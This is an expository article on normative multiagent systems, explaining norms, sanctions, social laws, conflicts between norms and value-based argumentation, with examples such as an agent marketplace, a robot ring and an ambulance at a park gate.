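# Why norms need justification by values in agent societies

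## Norms, values and agent societies

An agent society, or multiagent system, is a set of autonomous software agents, sometimes together with people, that act in a shared environment. Designers often govern such societies with norms, rules that oblige, permit or forbid an action for certain agents under certain conditions. From the late 2010s, several researchers argued that norms serve more general values, such as safety or equality, and that an agent society needs both its norms and an explicit representation of those values that a program can reason with.

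### A market of programs

In an online market where the traders are programs, one might sell a lamp manufacturer's stock, another might buy furnishings for a hotel chain, and several hundred more might belong to people the market's operator has never met. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) uses a virtual marketplace of this kind to explain why agent societies need rules. In ordinary commerce nothing physically prevents a seller from taking the money and never shipping the goods, or a buyer from refusing to pay for what it ordered, and the same is true when programs do the trading. People cope by signing contracts or relying on the rules of the place where they trade, usually with a third party to back those rules when the stakes are high.

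The programs mostly act for somebody. Noriega and colleagues treat each one as the representative of a principal, the person or firm it trades for. They hold that the principal bears the consequences when the program breaks a rule, much as a business owner answers for a government filing that an accountant prepared.

This market is hard to govern because it is an open system. Agents built by different parties may join it, so its designer cannot foresee every agent or situation. The operator cannot control how traders make their decisions. Traders come and go freely, their goals may conflict, and some will be malicious and others badly written. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, report a classification of artificial societies by Davidsson and Johansson, who concluded that the more open a society is, the more it has to rely on the owners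 and designers of individual agents for orderly behaviour. In a closed society, the people who run the environment may be able to ensure orderly behaviour themselves.

### The parts of a norm

Here is a norm that the operator might publish:

> If a buyer pays for an item on day t, the seller must hand it to a carrier by day t + 3. A seller that fails must refund the buyer and forfeits 10 per cent of the price from its deposit.

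This is an obligation. Its addressee is any agent in the role of seller, the action is handing over the item, and the condition is the buyer's payment. Agents can still break the norm, and the refund and the forfeit are the sanction, or penalty, for doing so. Norms typically address roles, as Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre observe in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*. This suits an open system because the operator can write the rule before knowing which agents will join. *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language* (2021) lists further properties, including a condition under which the norm expires and the type of thing it regulates. A norm can regulate a state of the environment instead of an action, as in "no listing may stay on display once the stock has run out".

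Such a rule can be modelled formally as a change in the state that an action leads to. In *Value alignment*, Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) describe the world as a set of states, with actions that move it from one state to another, and a norm as a logical formula that gives the conditions for an action and its consequences. In their example, a 20 per cent income tax changes the result of receiving a salary from a state in which the worker has the whole sum to one in which the worker has a fifth less. Similarly, the shipping norm changes the result of keeping a lamp sold for 100 euros from a state in which the seller has the lamp and the 100 euros to one in which the seller has the lamp and a loss of 10 euros.

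A prohibition in the same market might forbid sellers to bid on their own listings, and a permission might allow a seller to cancel an order if the item is damaged. Even if agents may already do whatever nobody has forbidden, permissions are useful because they can limit what a lower authority may forbid later. Grossi and colleagues illustrate this with a story from the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin. A king, Rex, appoints a minister who can make laws but cannot change the king's own. If Rex has permitted hunting on Saturdays and the minister then bans it for the whole week, the ban has no effect on Saturday. Such limits matter when several people write rules for the same norm system, the set of norms in force together in a society.

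### Regimentation and sanctions

The operator can enforce a norm by regimentation, which means making the forbidden action impossible. If traders must not bid more than they have on deposit, the market's software can reject any larger bid. The operator can also leave the action possible and attach a sanction to it. Noriega and colleagues credit this distinction in the field to Jones and Sergot and illustrate it with a bank, whose computers can ensure that an account is never overdrawn but cannot stop the customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Roughly, an operator can regiment what happens inside the computer system but can only discourage what happens outside it. The lamp is in a warehouse, outside the system, so the shipping norm needs a sanction.

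Where an operator could use either method, regimentation is attractive because it is predictable. It is also usually thought to make a system less flexible and less efficient, though Grossi and colleagues caution that researchers have rarely studied such assumptions formally. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) says that regimentation reduces agents' autonomy because it rules out some of the ways events in the system could have unfolded. *Governing Governance* (2017) adds an objection more directly related to values, which is that regimentation allows no exceptions even when an agent ought to break the norm, as when an emergency calls for driving above the speed limit.

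Sanctions require someone to watch for violations and impose the penalty, which tends to call for more norms. In the railway example of *Governing Governance*, a passenger who boards without a ticket should pay a fine, and the guard should remove from the train any passenger who refuses to pay. A penalty that is too low deters nobody, while one that is too high, in the view of Grossi and colleagues, leaves nothing to deter an agent that has already broken the norm once. They also describe an intermediate method, in which the system allows an action, checks it afterwards and undoes it if it broke the rule, as a database rolls back an update that conflicted with another.

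Some researchers doubt that a regimented rule, one that agents cannot violate, is a norm at all. To Noriega and colleagues, such a constraint looks more like a law of physics. Boella and colleagues define a normative multiagent system as one in which agents can decide whether to follow the norms and the system specifies how far agents may modify them. An agent needs a reason to keep a rule only if it can break it, and it then needs some standard for deciding whether to follow the rule, break it or help to change it.

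### Values

A value is a general standard, such as safety or equality, by which people or agents judge actions, states and norms as better or worse. An action or norm promotes a value when it makes things better by that standard and demotes it when it makes them worse.

Much of this vocabulary comes from the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Understanding values*, Schwartz (2022) gives six features that all values share. Values are beliefs tied to emotion. They refer to desirable goals that motivate people, apply across actions and situations, and serve as standards for evaluating actions, policies, people and events. People rank them by importance, and since almost any action bears on more than one value, the relative importance of the values involved guides what people do. Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values by the motivation behind each, among them security, power, benevolence,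 tradition and self-direction, and arranges them in a circle so that neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict. Pursuing achievement fits with pursuing power, for example, but is likely to get in the way of benevolence, because seeking one's own success leaves less room for helping others.

Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, reports support for this scheme's circular structure in samples from 67 nations, although people differ a good deal in how they rank the ten values. Researchers in 18 countries added questions about values they thought the list had missed, but the analysis revealed no eleventh basic value. Schwartz grants that no test could prove the list is complete.

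A value ordering ranks values by importance. It is partial if it leaves some pairs unranked. For example, the market's operator might rank the safety of buyers above the privacy of sellers but have no settled view on whether privacy matters more than low prices.

Only part of the psychology carries over to software. Sierra and colleagues keep the ideas that values serve as standards, refer to desirable goals and transcend specific actions, and they assume that each society adopts a finite set of values and ranks them. Their formal definitions leave out the tie to emotion. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, do not commit to Schwartz's ten values or any other fixed list, arguing that priorities differ between communities and that new values emerge with new technologies. Agent researchers thus use the psychological concept of a value as something general,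 ranked and used for judging, but rely much less on findings about which values people hold. Those findings are about human beings, so they do not directly support the idea that a program should contain a value ordering.

According to Schwartz, norms usually refer to specific actions, objects or situations, while values do not. A seller that ships a lamp on time in a box that is sure to break does not violate the shipping norm. The value of reliability also covers the box, as well as honest descriptions and prompt refunds. An agent typically either complies with a norm or does not, whereas an action can promote a value a little or a lot. A single norm can also affect several values. For example, a rule that sellers must prove their identity promotes safety but demotes privacy.

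Goals are harder to separate from values, partly because the sources use the terms in overlapping ways. In agent design, a goal is typically a state that an agent tries to bring about, and the agent can stop once it has done so. The hotel chain's program, for example, has the goal of getting forty lamps by Friday. Values have no such end point. Osman and d'Inverno quote the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who held that a person does not try to "reach" fairness; fairness guides what the person does. Schwartz defines values as "trans-situational" goals, but a goal that applies in every situation is never finished either, so the disagreement is mostly about wording. Sierra and colleagues define a value in a form that a program can use, as something that determines which of two states of the world is better and by how much. Someone who values equality between women and men prefers a state with equal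 pay to one without it. That preference can generate goals, such as closing the pay gap in one firm, but is not itself a goal. What "equality" or "fairness" means in a particular community is also disputed.

### The instrumental view and the claims inside it

According to the instrumental view of norms, the values that a norm serves justify it, and people should judge the norm by how well it serves those values. Sierra and colleagues start from a weaker claim, which they call the "usual teleological view", that norms are social means of promoting desired behaviour and discouraging undesired behaviour. Values supply the standard by which behaviour is desired. The instrumental view concerns the norm and leaves open the motives of those who follow it. The sociologist Göran Therborn, whose work Boella and colleagues summarise, distinguishes acting in order to do the right thing from acting as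 a means to an end. A trader might follow the shipping norm to do the right thing, even though the operator adopted it as a means to reliable trade.

The idea that norms need justification by values covers three separate claims that are easy to confuse. Schwartz combines two of them in saying that values "guide, justify, and explain attitudes, norms, opinions, and actions", a remark that Osman and d'Inverno quote with approval.

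The explanatory claim, that values explain why norms arose, is historical and may be false for particular norms. Boella and colleagues point out that norms can emerge without a legislator, either spontaneously or through negotiation. The three-day limit might exist only because most sellers already happened to ship within three days.

According to the justificatory claim, values supply the reason for having a norm, whatever its origin. The reliability that a deadline brings can justify it even if it began as a habit. But if established sellers pressed for a costly registration rule to keep newcomers out, their attachment to power explains the rule but does not justify it.

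The design claim is that agents, or at least their designers, need values in explicit form. Osman and d'Inverno defend a version of it, arguing that values should become a primary construct in AI alongside beliefs, intentions and norms.

The design claim does not follow from the other two. The operator might rank the values it cares about, safety and fair dealing, use that ranking to assess forty candidate rules, and publish the best twelve. Values would then explain the rules and, if the operator chose well, justify them, but the traders would receive only the twelve rules and a table of fines. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017) sets out a similar procedure, in which a regulatory authority selects norms by an optimisation that weighs their costs and the moral values they support. To its authors' knowledge, no earlier work had taken account of the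 values that norms support. The procedure uses values to select the norms, but does not require the agents who will live under those norms to represent any values.

Even the claim that the designer needs explicit values requires further argument. Schwartz notes that people are rarely conscious of their values when making everyday decisions, and an experienced operator might write twelve good rules by judgement alone, without listing what they are for.

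So the design claim needs another premise, roughly that questions will come up which the published rules do not settle, at a time when nobody who knows the purpose of the rules is on hand to answer. In a small closed system that may well be false. It is more plausible for open ones, where systems with only norms have run into difficulties. The researchers who defend the design claim point to four uses for explicit values:

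- When two norms require incompatible actions, an agent can give way on the one that serves the less important value.
- When a society has more candidate norms than it can sensibly adopt, values provide a measure for choosing among them.
- When a situation arises that the author of a norm did not foresee, values can guide an agent in deciding whether to break the norm, and a society in deciding how to amend it.
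- When people ask why a rule exists or why an agent broke it, the agent or the designer can answer with a reason instead of repeating the rule.

These uses require different parties to have the values. An operator can use them to choose among candidate norms before the market opens, without the traders knowing. But a trading program that has to decide whether to break a norm while the operator is unavailable cannot use a ranking of values stored only in the operator's files.

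## What went wrong in systems that had only norms

Before about 2016, researchers usually built agent societies with one of three designs: electronic institutions, social laws, or norms that emerge among agents that repeatedly play the same game. None of these designs included explicit values. Each worked well on the problem it was made for, and most later complaints concern situations outside that problem.

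### Three designs and their strengths

An electronic institution is software that carries every message the agents send to one another. Its designer divides the society's activities into scenes, such as registration, auction and payment, and writes a protocol for each scene that lists which role may send which message at which point. ISLANDER, which Esteva, de la Cruz and Sierra presented in 2002, is an editor for writing these specifications. In the lamp market, the auction scene might accept bids only from buyers, only above the current price, and only until the lot closes. This applies regimentation to a whole conversation. It is useful in an open system because the operator can prevent a badly written trader from bidding out of turn without inspecting its code, though the trader can still lose money.

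A social law restricts what agents may do in a model of their environment. The designer works out which actions could lead to a bad state and deletes them in advance. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, define when such a law is useful. Take two agents with sets of strategies S₁ and S₂, and treat a goal as the set of strategy pairs that achieve it. A law forbids some strategies in each set. It is useful if it meets two conditions:

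- For every safety goal g (something that must always hold), each pair of permitted strategies (s₁, s₂) belongs to g.
- For every liveness goal g (something an agent may want to reach), that agent has a permitted strategy that achieves g whatever permitted strategy the other agent chooses.

Their main example is a ring of stations on an assembly line. At each step a robot can move one station clockwise, move one station back or stay where it is, and two robots collide if they are at the same station. Each robot can see whether the two stations on either side of it are occupied. The simplest useful law requires every robot to move clockwise at every step. All the robots then move at the same speed, so none collide and each passes every station within one circuit, but they have no choice about how to move.

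Fitoussi and Tennenholtz therefore give a looser law. A robot may not stay put if another is directly behind it, and it may move back only if the two stations behind it are free. This is safe because a robot with another directly behind it must move forward, out of the way, and if the other is two stations behind, the first cannot back into the gap that the other may be about to enter. Moving forward is always legal, so every robot can still reach every station. The guarantee holds whatever programs the robots run, as long as they obey the law, and the robots never have to negotiate.

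In research on emergent norms, no designer set the norms. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players end up with 1 point each. Repeating the game changes this, because players can punish past defections. Simulations by Axelrod in 1986 and by Mahmoud and colleagues in 2015 suggested that norms tend to collapse without punishment, and the 2015 work found that agents must also punish those who fail to punish.

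This line of work addressed whether agents with their own interests would keep obeying social laws, a question the theory of social laws had mostly put aside. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that the theory assumed agents obey the law their designer supplies, and that some laws may be irrational to obey if each agent has a different designer.

### The diagnosis

In *When and How to Violate Norms* (2016), Bench-Capon and Modgil argued that neither deleting actions nor giving agents a set of rules is adequate in an open system. They published a longer version in 2017.

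Bench-Capon and Modgil object to deleting actions because a proof about a social law holds only for the model it was proved in. Their example is a park whose bollards keep out an ambulance. The looser law for the ring can also fail badly. Suppose three robots stand in a row and the front one breaks down. The middle robot may not stay put or move back, because there is a robot directly behind it. Its only legal move is forward, into the broken robot. The law was proved to prevent collisions, but here it requires one, because the model had no state in which a robot could not move. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz note that an agent with a faulty sensor might break the law, in which case nothing guarantees the specification, but they leave the matter to later work.

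Explicit rules leave the agent able to act, but they have gaps and can conflict. Bench-Capon and Modgil point to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. In fiction, following these laws can produce the outcomes they were meant to prevent. Lawyers have principles for choosing between conflicting rules, such as preferring the more specific one, but these don't help when no rule covers the case.

Sanctions can make matters worse by making a dangerous choice cheaper than a safe one. Suppose a seller in the lamp market finds, two days after taking payment for a 100-euro lamp, that the wiring may cause a fire. Under the shipping norm, the seller must refund the buyer and forfeit 10 euros if it holds the lamp back, while shipping it counts as compliance.

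How much this matters depends on the type of sanction. Bench-Capon and Modgil distinguish sanctions that work as a charge, like a library fine, from those meant to deter. A conscientious seller can treat 10 euros as a charge and keep the lamp. But a penalty high enough to stop nearly every breach will also stop the breaches that ought to happen. The operator could waive the penalty for those, but only if it agrees that they were justified, and authorities often don't agree. Bench-Capon and Modgil give Gandhi and Mandela as examples. The operator can't solve this by enforcing norms less often either, because agents that expect to escape punishment will also break norms for no good reason.

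Their remaining complaint is about justification. They model Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper, in which the ant works all summer while the grasshopper sings, and in winter the hungry grasshopper asks for food. The ant can refuse or give. Deleting the transition for giving enforces the fable's lesson, while deleting the one for refusing enforces the lesson of the parable of the prodigal son, whose father takes him back. Either deletion is easy to make and verify, but nothing in the bare transition system favours one or gives the ant a reason to accept it. The 2017 version describes a similar gap in agents built on beliefs, desires and intentions. Such an agent typically draws its goals from a fixed list, so it can explain why a desire is active now but not why it has that desire at all.

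Some of these complaints support the case for values more than others. The point about unmodelled situations also applies to Bench-Capon and Modgil's own method, which reasons over a transition system with values attached to its transitions. If the seller's program cannot represent faulty wiring, ranking safety first will not help it. Values have an advantage here only if the agent notices something new. It can then assess the new situation by the value ordering it already has, whereas a list of deleted transitions covers only the states in the original model.

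Part of the diagnosis also dates back to 1993, when Meyer and Wieringa, whom Boella and colleagues quote, complained that designers often rule out illegal behaviour by specification when they should specify what happens if it occurs. They proposed using deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, which can express that an action is possible but illegal. Boella and colleagues concluded similarly in 2006 that norms are soft constraints and that a system has to deal with violations, but neither proposal requires values.

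Other remedies also do without values. In *KONT*, Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh compare norm systems by how far each serves safety goals or liveness goals. They observe that restrictions made for safety hinder liveness, particularly in medical emergencies. A designer could use such a comparison to loosen a rule before an emergency, but it would not tell an agent what to do in an emergency the designer had not foreseen.

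### What the experiments on games show

The 2017 version adds evidence against treating game theory as a justification for norms. In the Dictator Game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. In the Ultimatum Game, the other player can reject the offer, and then neither gets anything. If players care only about their own money, the dictator should keep everything, and the Ultimatum Game proposer should offer the smallest possible amount, which the other player should accept.

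People do not play this way. Bench-Capon and Modgil cite Engel's 2011 review of 131 Dictator Games, Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen's review of 37 papers on the Ultimatum Game, and a study by Henrich and colleagues that used the same method in fifteen small societies. They report that none of these studies matched the standard prediction, and that in the fifteen societies the departures were greatest where people cooperated and traded more. They conclude that the norms of such societies cannot plausibly be justified by the standard models and their Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices that no player can improve on by changing alone.

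The evidence is good, but it shows only that people don't act purely to maximise their own money. A game theorist can accept that, add a concern for fairness to the players' payoffs and look for equilibria again. The experiments also tested people, whereas a trading program can be built to maximise only its owner's profit. The standard model may be fairly accurate for a market of such programs. The findings matter most in societies that include people, or whose programs are supposed to act as their owners would.

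A better reason to doubt the justification, and one that does not depend on the experiments, is that an equilibrium shows only that a pattern of behaviour can last, not that anyone should want it. In 2014, Lloyd-Kelly and colleagues simulated repeated prisoner's dilemmas and found stable cycles in which two agents took turns. Some of these cycles benefited one agent more than the other. Both agents still did better than if they had always defected, so the arrangement could persist, but that does not show it was fair. In a related argument at a 2012 seminar, Max Knobbout said that formal languages for norms generally do not specify what incentive agents have to comply, while the game-theoretic approach does not explain where the agents' preferences come from (reported in Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2012, in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*).

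### Comparing norm systems without values

Often several norm systems will do the job, and a designer has to choose one. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, list the criteria that researchers had used for this before values:

- **Minimality.** A useful law is minimal if no other useful law permits everything it permits and more besides.
- **Simplicity.** One law is simpler than another if agents need fewer capabilities to follow it.
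- **Liberality.** One norm system is more liberal than another if it places fewer constraints on agents. A rule to give way to cars from the left is more liberal than a rule to give way to any approaching car.
- **Compactness.** A norm system is compact if it does its work with few norms, for example by replacing several specific ones with one general one.
- **Stability.** A norm system is stable if agents with their own interests have no reason to abandon it while others comply.

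Fitoussi and Tennenholtz give good practical reasons for these criteria. They argue that a minimal law leaves agents free to adapt when their goals or surroundings change, and that a less restrictive law may be easier to enforce. But the criteria can be hard to apply. They prove that even deciding whether a designer can lift a single prohibition and still have a useful law is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently.

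Two norm systems can tie on all five criteria and still treat people very differently. Suppose two kitchens each have one robot on a ring of twenty stations, numbered clockwise. Kitchen A sends hot meals from station 1 to station 2, and kitchen B sends them from station 2 to station 1. Under the looser law above, A's robot can always deliver in one step. B's robot may sometimes be able to move back one station, but the law guarantees delivery only by the clockwise route, which takes nineteen steps.

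Reversing every direction in the law produces its mirror image, which is just as minimal, simple, liberal and compact. It is also just as stable, since the two kitchens have only swapped places. But now B's meals, rather than A's, are sure to arrive hot.

An example from Serramia and colleagues, about border control at an airport, makes the same point with people. Two norm systems let all passengers cross, but one requires locals to fill in a form and the other requires visitors to do so. If there are as many locals as visitors and the penalties are the same, none of the five criteria separates the two systems, even though travellers would notice the difference.

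Fitoussi and Tennenholtz saw this gap. They write that minimal laws need not be unique, and that choosing among them may require "some other exogenous criterion", meaning one from outside the theory. They mention one from economics, which is to pick the law that gives the designer the most utility. A designer could also choose by values, but naming some values does not always break the tie. The two border systems in the example score the same on free movement and safety, because the form has the same effect on each value whoever fills it in. To separate them, the designer would need to add a value such as equal treatment of locals and foreigners.

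The older criteria also rested on value judgements. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz recommend minimality because it gives agents freedom, and they accept that a designer who cares little about flexibility might prefer a stricter law. The choice therefore depends on how much freedom matters in a particular system. Because the older work built such judgements into the choice of criterion, nobody could rank them against safety or fairness.

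### The turn to values

Research on norms took the idea of reasoning with values largely from law and the theory of argument. Berman and Hafner proposed in 1993 that a program faced with conflicting precedents should follow the one that serves the preferred purpose. In 2003 Bench-Capon developed this into a formal theory in which the outcome of an argument depends on how its audience ranks values. In 2007 he and Atkinson attached values to the transitions in the same general type of model that other researchers were using to study social laws.

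Specialists in norms took some time to follow. None of the seven working groups at the 2012 seminar had values as its theme, although several talks pointed towards them. In the report by Andrighetto and colleagues, Gennaro Di Tosto suggests using values to deal with norm change and conflicts between norms, and Aditya Ghose argues that objectives to be optimised underlie most other norms. Henrique Lopes-Cardoso maintains that approaches that constrain behaviour cannot work for open systems of autonomous agents. Frank Dignum asks what norms add to a system and whether the agents in a normative system should contain value systems. Two years later, as Serramia and colleagues note, Kohler and colleagues brought values into multi-agent institutions in a study of fairness in resource allocation.

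The main group of papers dates from 2016 to 2019. Bench-Capon and Modgil presented a short version of their argument at a 2016 workshop on AI for justice, and fuller papers followed. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* presented a norm-selection procedure in 2017, which Serramia and colleagues worked out in more detail in 2018. Sierra and colleagues first presented their formal account of value alignment at a workshop in 2019.

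These researchers were also responding to events outside their field. Bench-Capon and Modgil open by noting that autonomous driving, autonomous warfare and the use of big data against crime and terrorism were approaching. Serramia and colleagues cite the ethics initiative of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, which had a committee on embedding values into autonomous systems. The 2017 paper also cites an open letter by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark on research priorities for beneficial AI. Russell was by then a prominent advocate of aligning the objectives of AI systems with human values.

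In a footnote to the 2017 paper, an anonymous reviewer disputes the idea that earlier researchers overlooked values or thought them irrelevant. Formal work in the field, the reviewer wrote, often aims at mathematical theorems, such as results relating the expressive power of a logic to the difficulty of computing with it. It is not obvious that the people doing this work believed values should be left out. They may have concentrated on norms, in the crude sense of forbidden transitions, because the formal tools of the time could handle little more.

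The older papers give some support for this. If lifting even one prohibition is NP-hard, starting with simple models was reasonable. By 2018 the tools had improved for at least one task, norm selection. Serramia and colleagues found that adding values did not make it much harder for a standard solver. Bench-Capon and Modgil did not contest the reviewer's account, but replied that agents such as driverless cars would need to reason with values, and be able to violate norms, before anyone could deploy them. Companies have since put driverless taxis on public roads, although researchers had not settled the question.

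## Settling conflicts between norms

Two norms conflict when they apply to the same situation and an agent cannot comply with both. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024), which builds on work by the legal philosopher Alf Ross, sorts conflicts by how the norms overlap. In a direct conflict, the norms concern the same behaviour, as when one market rule requires sellers to show their address and another forbids it. In an indirect conflict, one behaviour includes the other. For example, a rule against sharing buyers' personal data conflicts with a rule that sellers must give the carrier the buyer's address. In an intersecting conflict, the behaviours overlap but neither includes the other. If sellers must send urgent orders by air but must not send batteries by air, the two rules conflict when a buyer places an urgent order for batteries.

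A norm can also forbid a step needed for an action that another norm permits or requires. *Classifying Norm Conflicts using Learned Semantic Representations* (2019) gives the example of a norm that forbids entering an area and another that allows people to help anyone in danger there. An ambulance crew outside a park that bans vehicles faces a stronger version of this conflict, because the crew has a duty to help.

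### Methods that need no values

Lawyers have traditional principles for resolving conflicts between rules, and researchers who build programs for legal reasoning have borrowed them. One is to prefer the more specific rule. If sellers must ship within three days, but sellers of antiques must hold each item for a week while an expert checks it, the antiques rule applies to antiques. This principle doesn't settle the ambulance case because neither rule is more specific than the other. The ban covers every vehicle but only inside the park, while the duty to help covers people everywhere but only in emergencies.

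Another principle is to prefer the later rule. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) gives formal proofs, without mentioning values, that norms a person states over time can be reconciled for every type of conflict in its classification. In its example, an agent must not share Karli's health information until she tells it to share her conditions with her children. If she later forbids it to share any personal information with her family, the prohibition overrides the earlier instruction.

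Following the later norm is sensible when both instructions come from Karli, because the later one shows that she has changed her mind. Dates are a worse guide when nobody considered the conflict. Suppose a council banned vehicles from its park in 1990 and created a duty to help the injured in 2005. The duty is the later rule, so an ambulance may enter. If the council then reissued its old by-laws in 2010 without changing a word, the ban would become the later rule and the ambulance would have to stay out.

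A program can also prefer the rule from the higher authority. If the duty to help comes from a national statute and the ban from the council, the program lets the ambulance in without referring to values. This preference doesn't settle the conflict if the council wrote both rules. It can also conflict with the preference for later rules, as when the statute dates from 2005 and the ban from 2010. Somebody then has to decide which principle takes priority.

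Finally, a designer can set the priorities by hand. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) does this for a robot vacuum cleaner that shares rooms with a person. Each norm is a pair ⟨w, φ⟩, where φ is a formula describing how events should unfold over time and w is a positive number representing the norm's importance. The weights let the robot choose between plans when it cannot satisfy all its norms. If it only looked for the plan most likely to satisfy every norm, it would have no basis for choosing in such cases, because every plan would have a probability of zero.

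Hand-written weights can settle any conflict between norms with different weights, but they can't settle one involving a norm that someone adds later without a weight. Weights such as 5 and 3 also don't show why the designer chose them, so whoever weights the new norm must work out the reasoning again.

### Berman and Hafner's hunting cases

The value-based alternative goes back to Berman and Hafner's 1993 proposal for deciding between conflicting precedents. Bench-Capon, in *The Missing Link Revisited*, retells their three cases, which American law students still meet:

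- In *Pierson v Post* (1805), Post was hunting a fox on open land when Pierson killed it and carried it off. Post lost, because he had never had possession of the fox.
- In *Keeble v Hickeringill* (1707), Keeble made his living by luring wild ducks to his pond and shooting them. Hickeringill scared them away out of malice. Keeble won, although he had not caught the ducks either.
- In *Young v Hitchens* (1844), Young had almost closed a large net around some fish when Hitchens, another commercial fisherman, went through the gap and took them. Young lost.

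Suppose a program is given the first two results and has to decide the third. It can extract rules and priorities from the precedents. *Keeble* shows that earning a living on one's own land outweighs not having caught the animal. *Pierson* shows that a hunter on open land loses if he has caught nothing and has no other point in his favour. Young was earning his living, but he was on open water, had not secured the fish and faced a competitor who was also earning a living. Neither precedent covers that combination. Bench-Capon shows that the program's rules would be consistent whether it added a priority for Young or one for Hitchens.

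In *Pierson* the court wanted certainty, since giving rights to whoever first saw or chased an animal would cause many quarrels. In *Keeble* it wanted to encourage a trade that supplied the nation's markets, and this outweighed certainty. In *Young* the same fish would reach the same markets whoever caught them, so the economic purpose favoured neither man, and the remaining consideration, certainty, favoured Hitchens.

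Berman and Hafner already knew how the case had ended when they gave this neat explanation. Bench-Capon acknowledges that other orderings of the purposes fit the decisions, and that such a model's predictions depend heavily on which facts it represents. He also describes an imaginary case that the precedents leave open, in which a professional hunter shoots ducks on someone else's pond. Respect for property favours the pond's owner if owning the pond gives him a claim to the ducks; otherwise, the hunter's trade prevails. People who rank property, trade and certainty the same way could still disagree about this case, because they disagree about which outcome serves property.

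*An exercise in formalising teleological case-based reasoning* (2002) gave a formal method for comparing conflicting precedents by their values. Other researchers extended the idea from judges choosing between verdicts to agents choosing between actions.

### From labelled moves to arguments

The model in Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Value-based Argumentation* starts with a transition system of the kind used for social laws. Each transition between states is a joint action, with one action from every agent involved, because the state an agent reaches usually depends on what others do.

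The function δ specifies how each move between states affects each value. For a move from state q to state q′ and a value v, δ(q, q′, v) is + if the move promotes v, − if it demotes v and = if it makes no difference.

A program can then use the labels to build arguments with a standard pattern: in circumstances R, the agent should do A, which leads to S, which achieves goal G, which promotes value V. *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, also gives a negative version, which recommends an action because it avoids a result that would demote a value. An opponent can attack such an argument with seventeen critical questions. The opponent can dispute the circumstances, the consequences or the label, propose another way to promote the same value, point to a side effect that demotes a different value, or ask whether other agents will do their part.

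The program next has to decide which arguments to accept. In 1995 Phan Minh Dung proposed treating a debate as a graph, with arguments as points and attacks as arrows. In Dung's system, an argument is defeated by any attacker unless something else defeats that attacker. This rule suits disputes about facts better than disputes about what to do. If Sarah buys a new car, she cannot afford a holiday. That is an argument against the holiday, but she can reasonably ignore that argument if she cares more about the holiday than the car.

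A value-based argumentation framework therefore adds a value to each argument and a set of audiences. An audience is a person, agent or group identified by its value ordering. The main definition is short:

> Argument a defeats argument b for an audience if a attacks b and the audience does not rank b's value above a's.

To find out which arguments an audience should accept, a program deletes every attack that fails for that audience and applies Dung's method to the remaining graph. It looks for a preferred extension, which is a set of arguments that meets two conditions and cannot be enlarged without breaking them. No argument in the set defeats another, and the set defeats every argument that defeats one of its members.

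### An ambulance at the park gate

Suppose a visitor has a heart attack in the middle of a park where vehicles are banned. The ban exists to keep the park quiet, and an ambulance crew's duty to help exists to save lives. The crew cannot arrive in time on foot, so they can either break the ban by driving in or obey it and arrive too late.

| Action | Result | Life | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive in | Patient treated, park disturbed | + | − |
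| Stay outside | Patient dies, park quiet | − | = |

Three of these labels give the crew an argument:

- A: Drive in, because treating the patient promotes life.
- B: Do not drive in, because the noise demotes quiet.
- C: Do not stay outside, because the patient's death demotes life.

Argument B combines the ban with its purpose, and arguments A and C each combine the duty to help with a purpose. The crew must either drive in or stay outside, so A and B attack each other, as do B and C.

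An audience that ranks life above quiet can disregard both of B's attacks, because B promotes the lower-ranked value. A and C still defeat B. The preferred extension is {A, C}, so the crew should drive in.

For an audience that ranks quiet above life, the attacks by A and C fail while B's succeed. The preferred extension is {B}, so the crew should stay outside. This ordering is callous, but the definitions allow it. They determine only what follows from an ordering, and whether the ordering is acceptable requires a separate argument.

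Opposed audiences can still agree on what to do if the facts are decisive. Suppose the crew learn that someone has already carried the patient out by another gate. This fact attacks both A and C. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest giving factual arguments the value of truth and requiring every audience to rank truth first, so that nobody can reject a fact because they dislike its consequences. Both audiences then accept that the ambulance should stay outside.

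Each audience got a single answer because the example meets a condition that Bench-Capon identified. If every cycle of attacks includes arguments with at least two different values, each audience has exactly one preferred extension, and it is not empty. This is because every such cycle must contain an attack by an argument with the cycle's lowest-ranked value on an argument with a higher-ranked one. That attack fails, which breaks the cycle. Once every cycle is broken, a program can accept the arguments that nothing defeats, reject those they defeat, and repeat with the rest until none remain.

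The proof holds only if the audience has ranked the values in the cycle. If the council ranks neither life nor quiet above the other, all the attacks succeed. The framework then gives two preferred extensions, {A, C} and {B}, and no reason to choose between them.

Even when each audience ranks its values completely, comparing audiences can be hard. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that deciding whether an argument is acceptable under at least one possible ordering is NP-complete, and deciding whether it is acceptable under every ordering is coNP-complete. A program can quickly work out what one audience should accept, but no known method can efficiently find, for every framework, the conclusions that all possible audiences share.

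### When both norms serve the same value

The council probably meant the ban to protect safety as well as quiet, since fast vehicles are dangerous to people on foot. In Bench-Capon's account, the park can serve none of its purposes unless it is safe. If the ban is justified by the safety of park users, so is the rescue, because the patient is a park user.

Now A, B and C all have the same value, safety. No audience can rank one argument's value above another's, so every attack succeeds, and {A, C} and {B} are again both preferred extensions. The condition for a unique result fails under every ordering of values.

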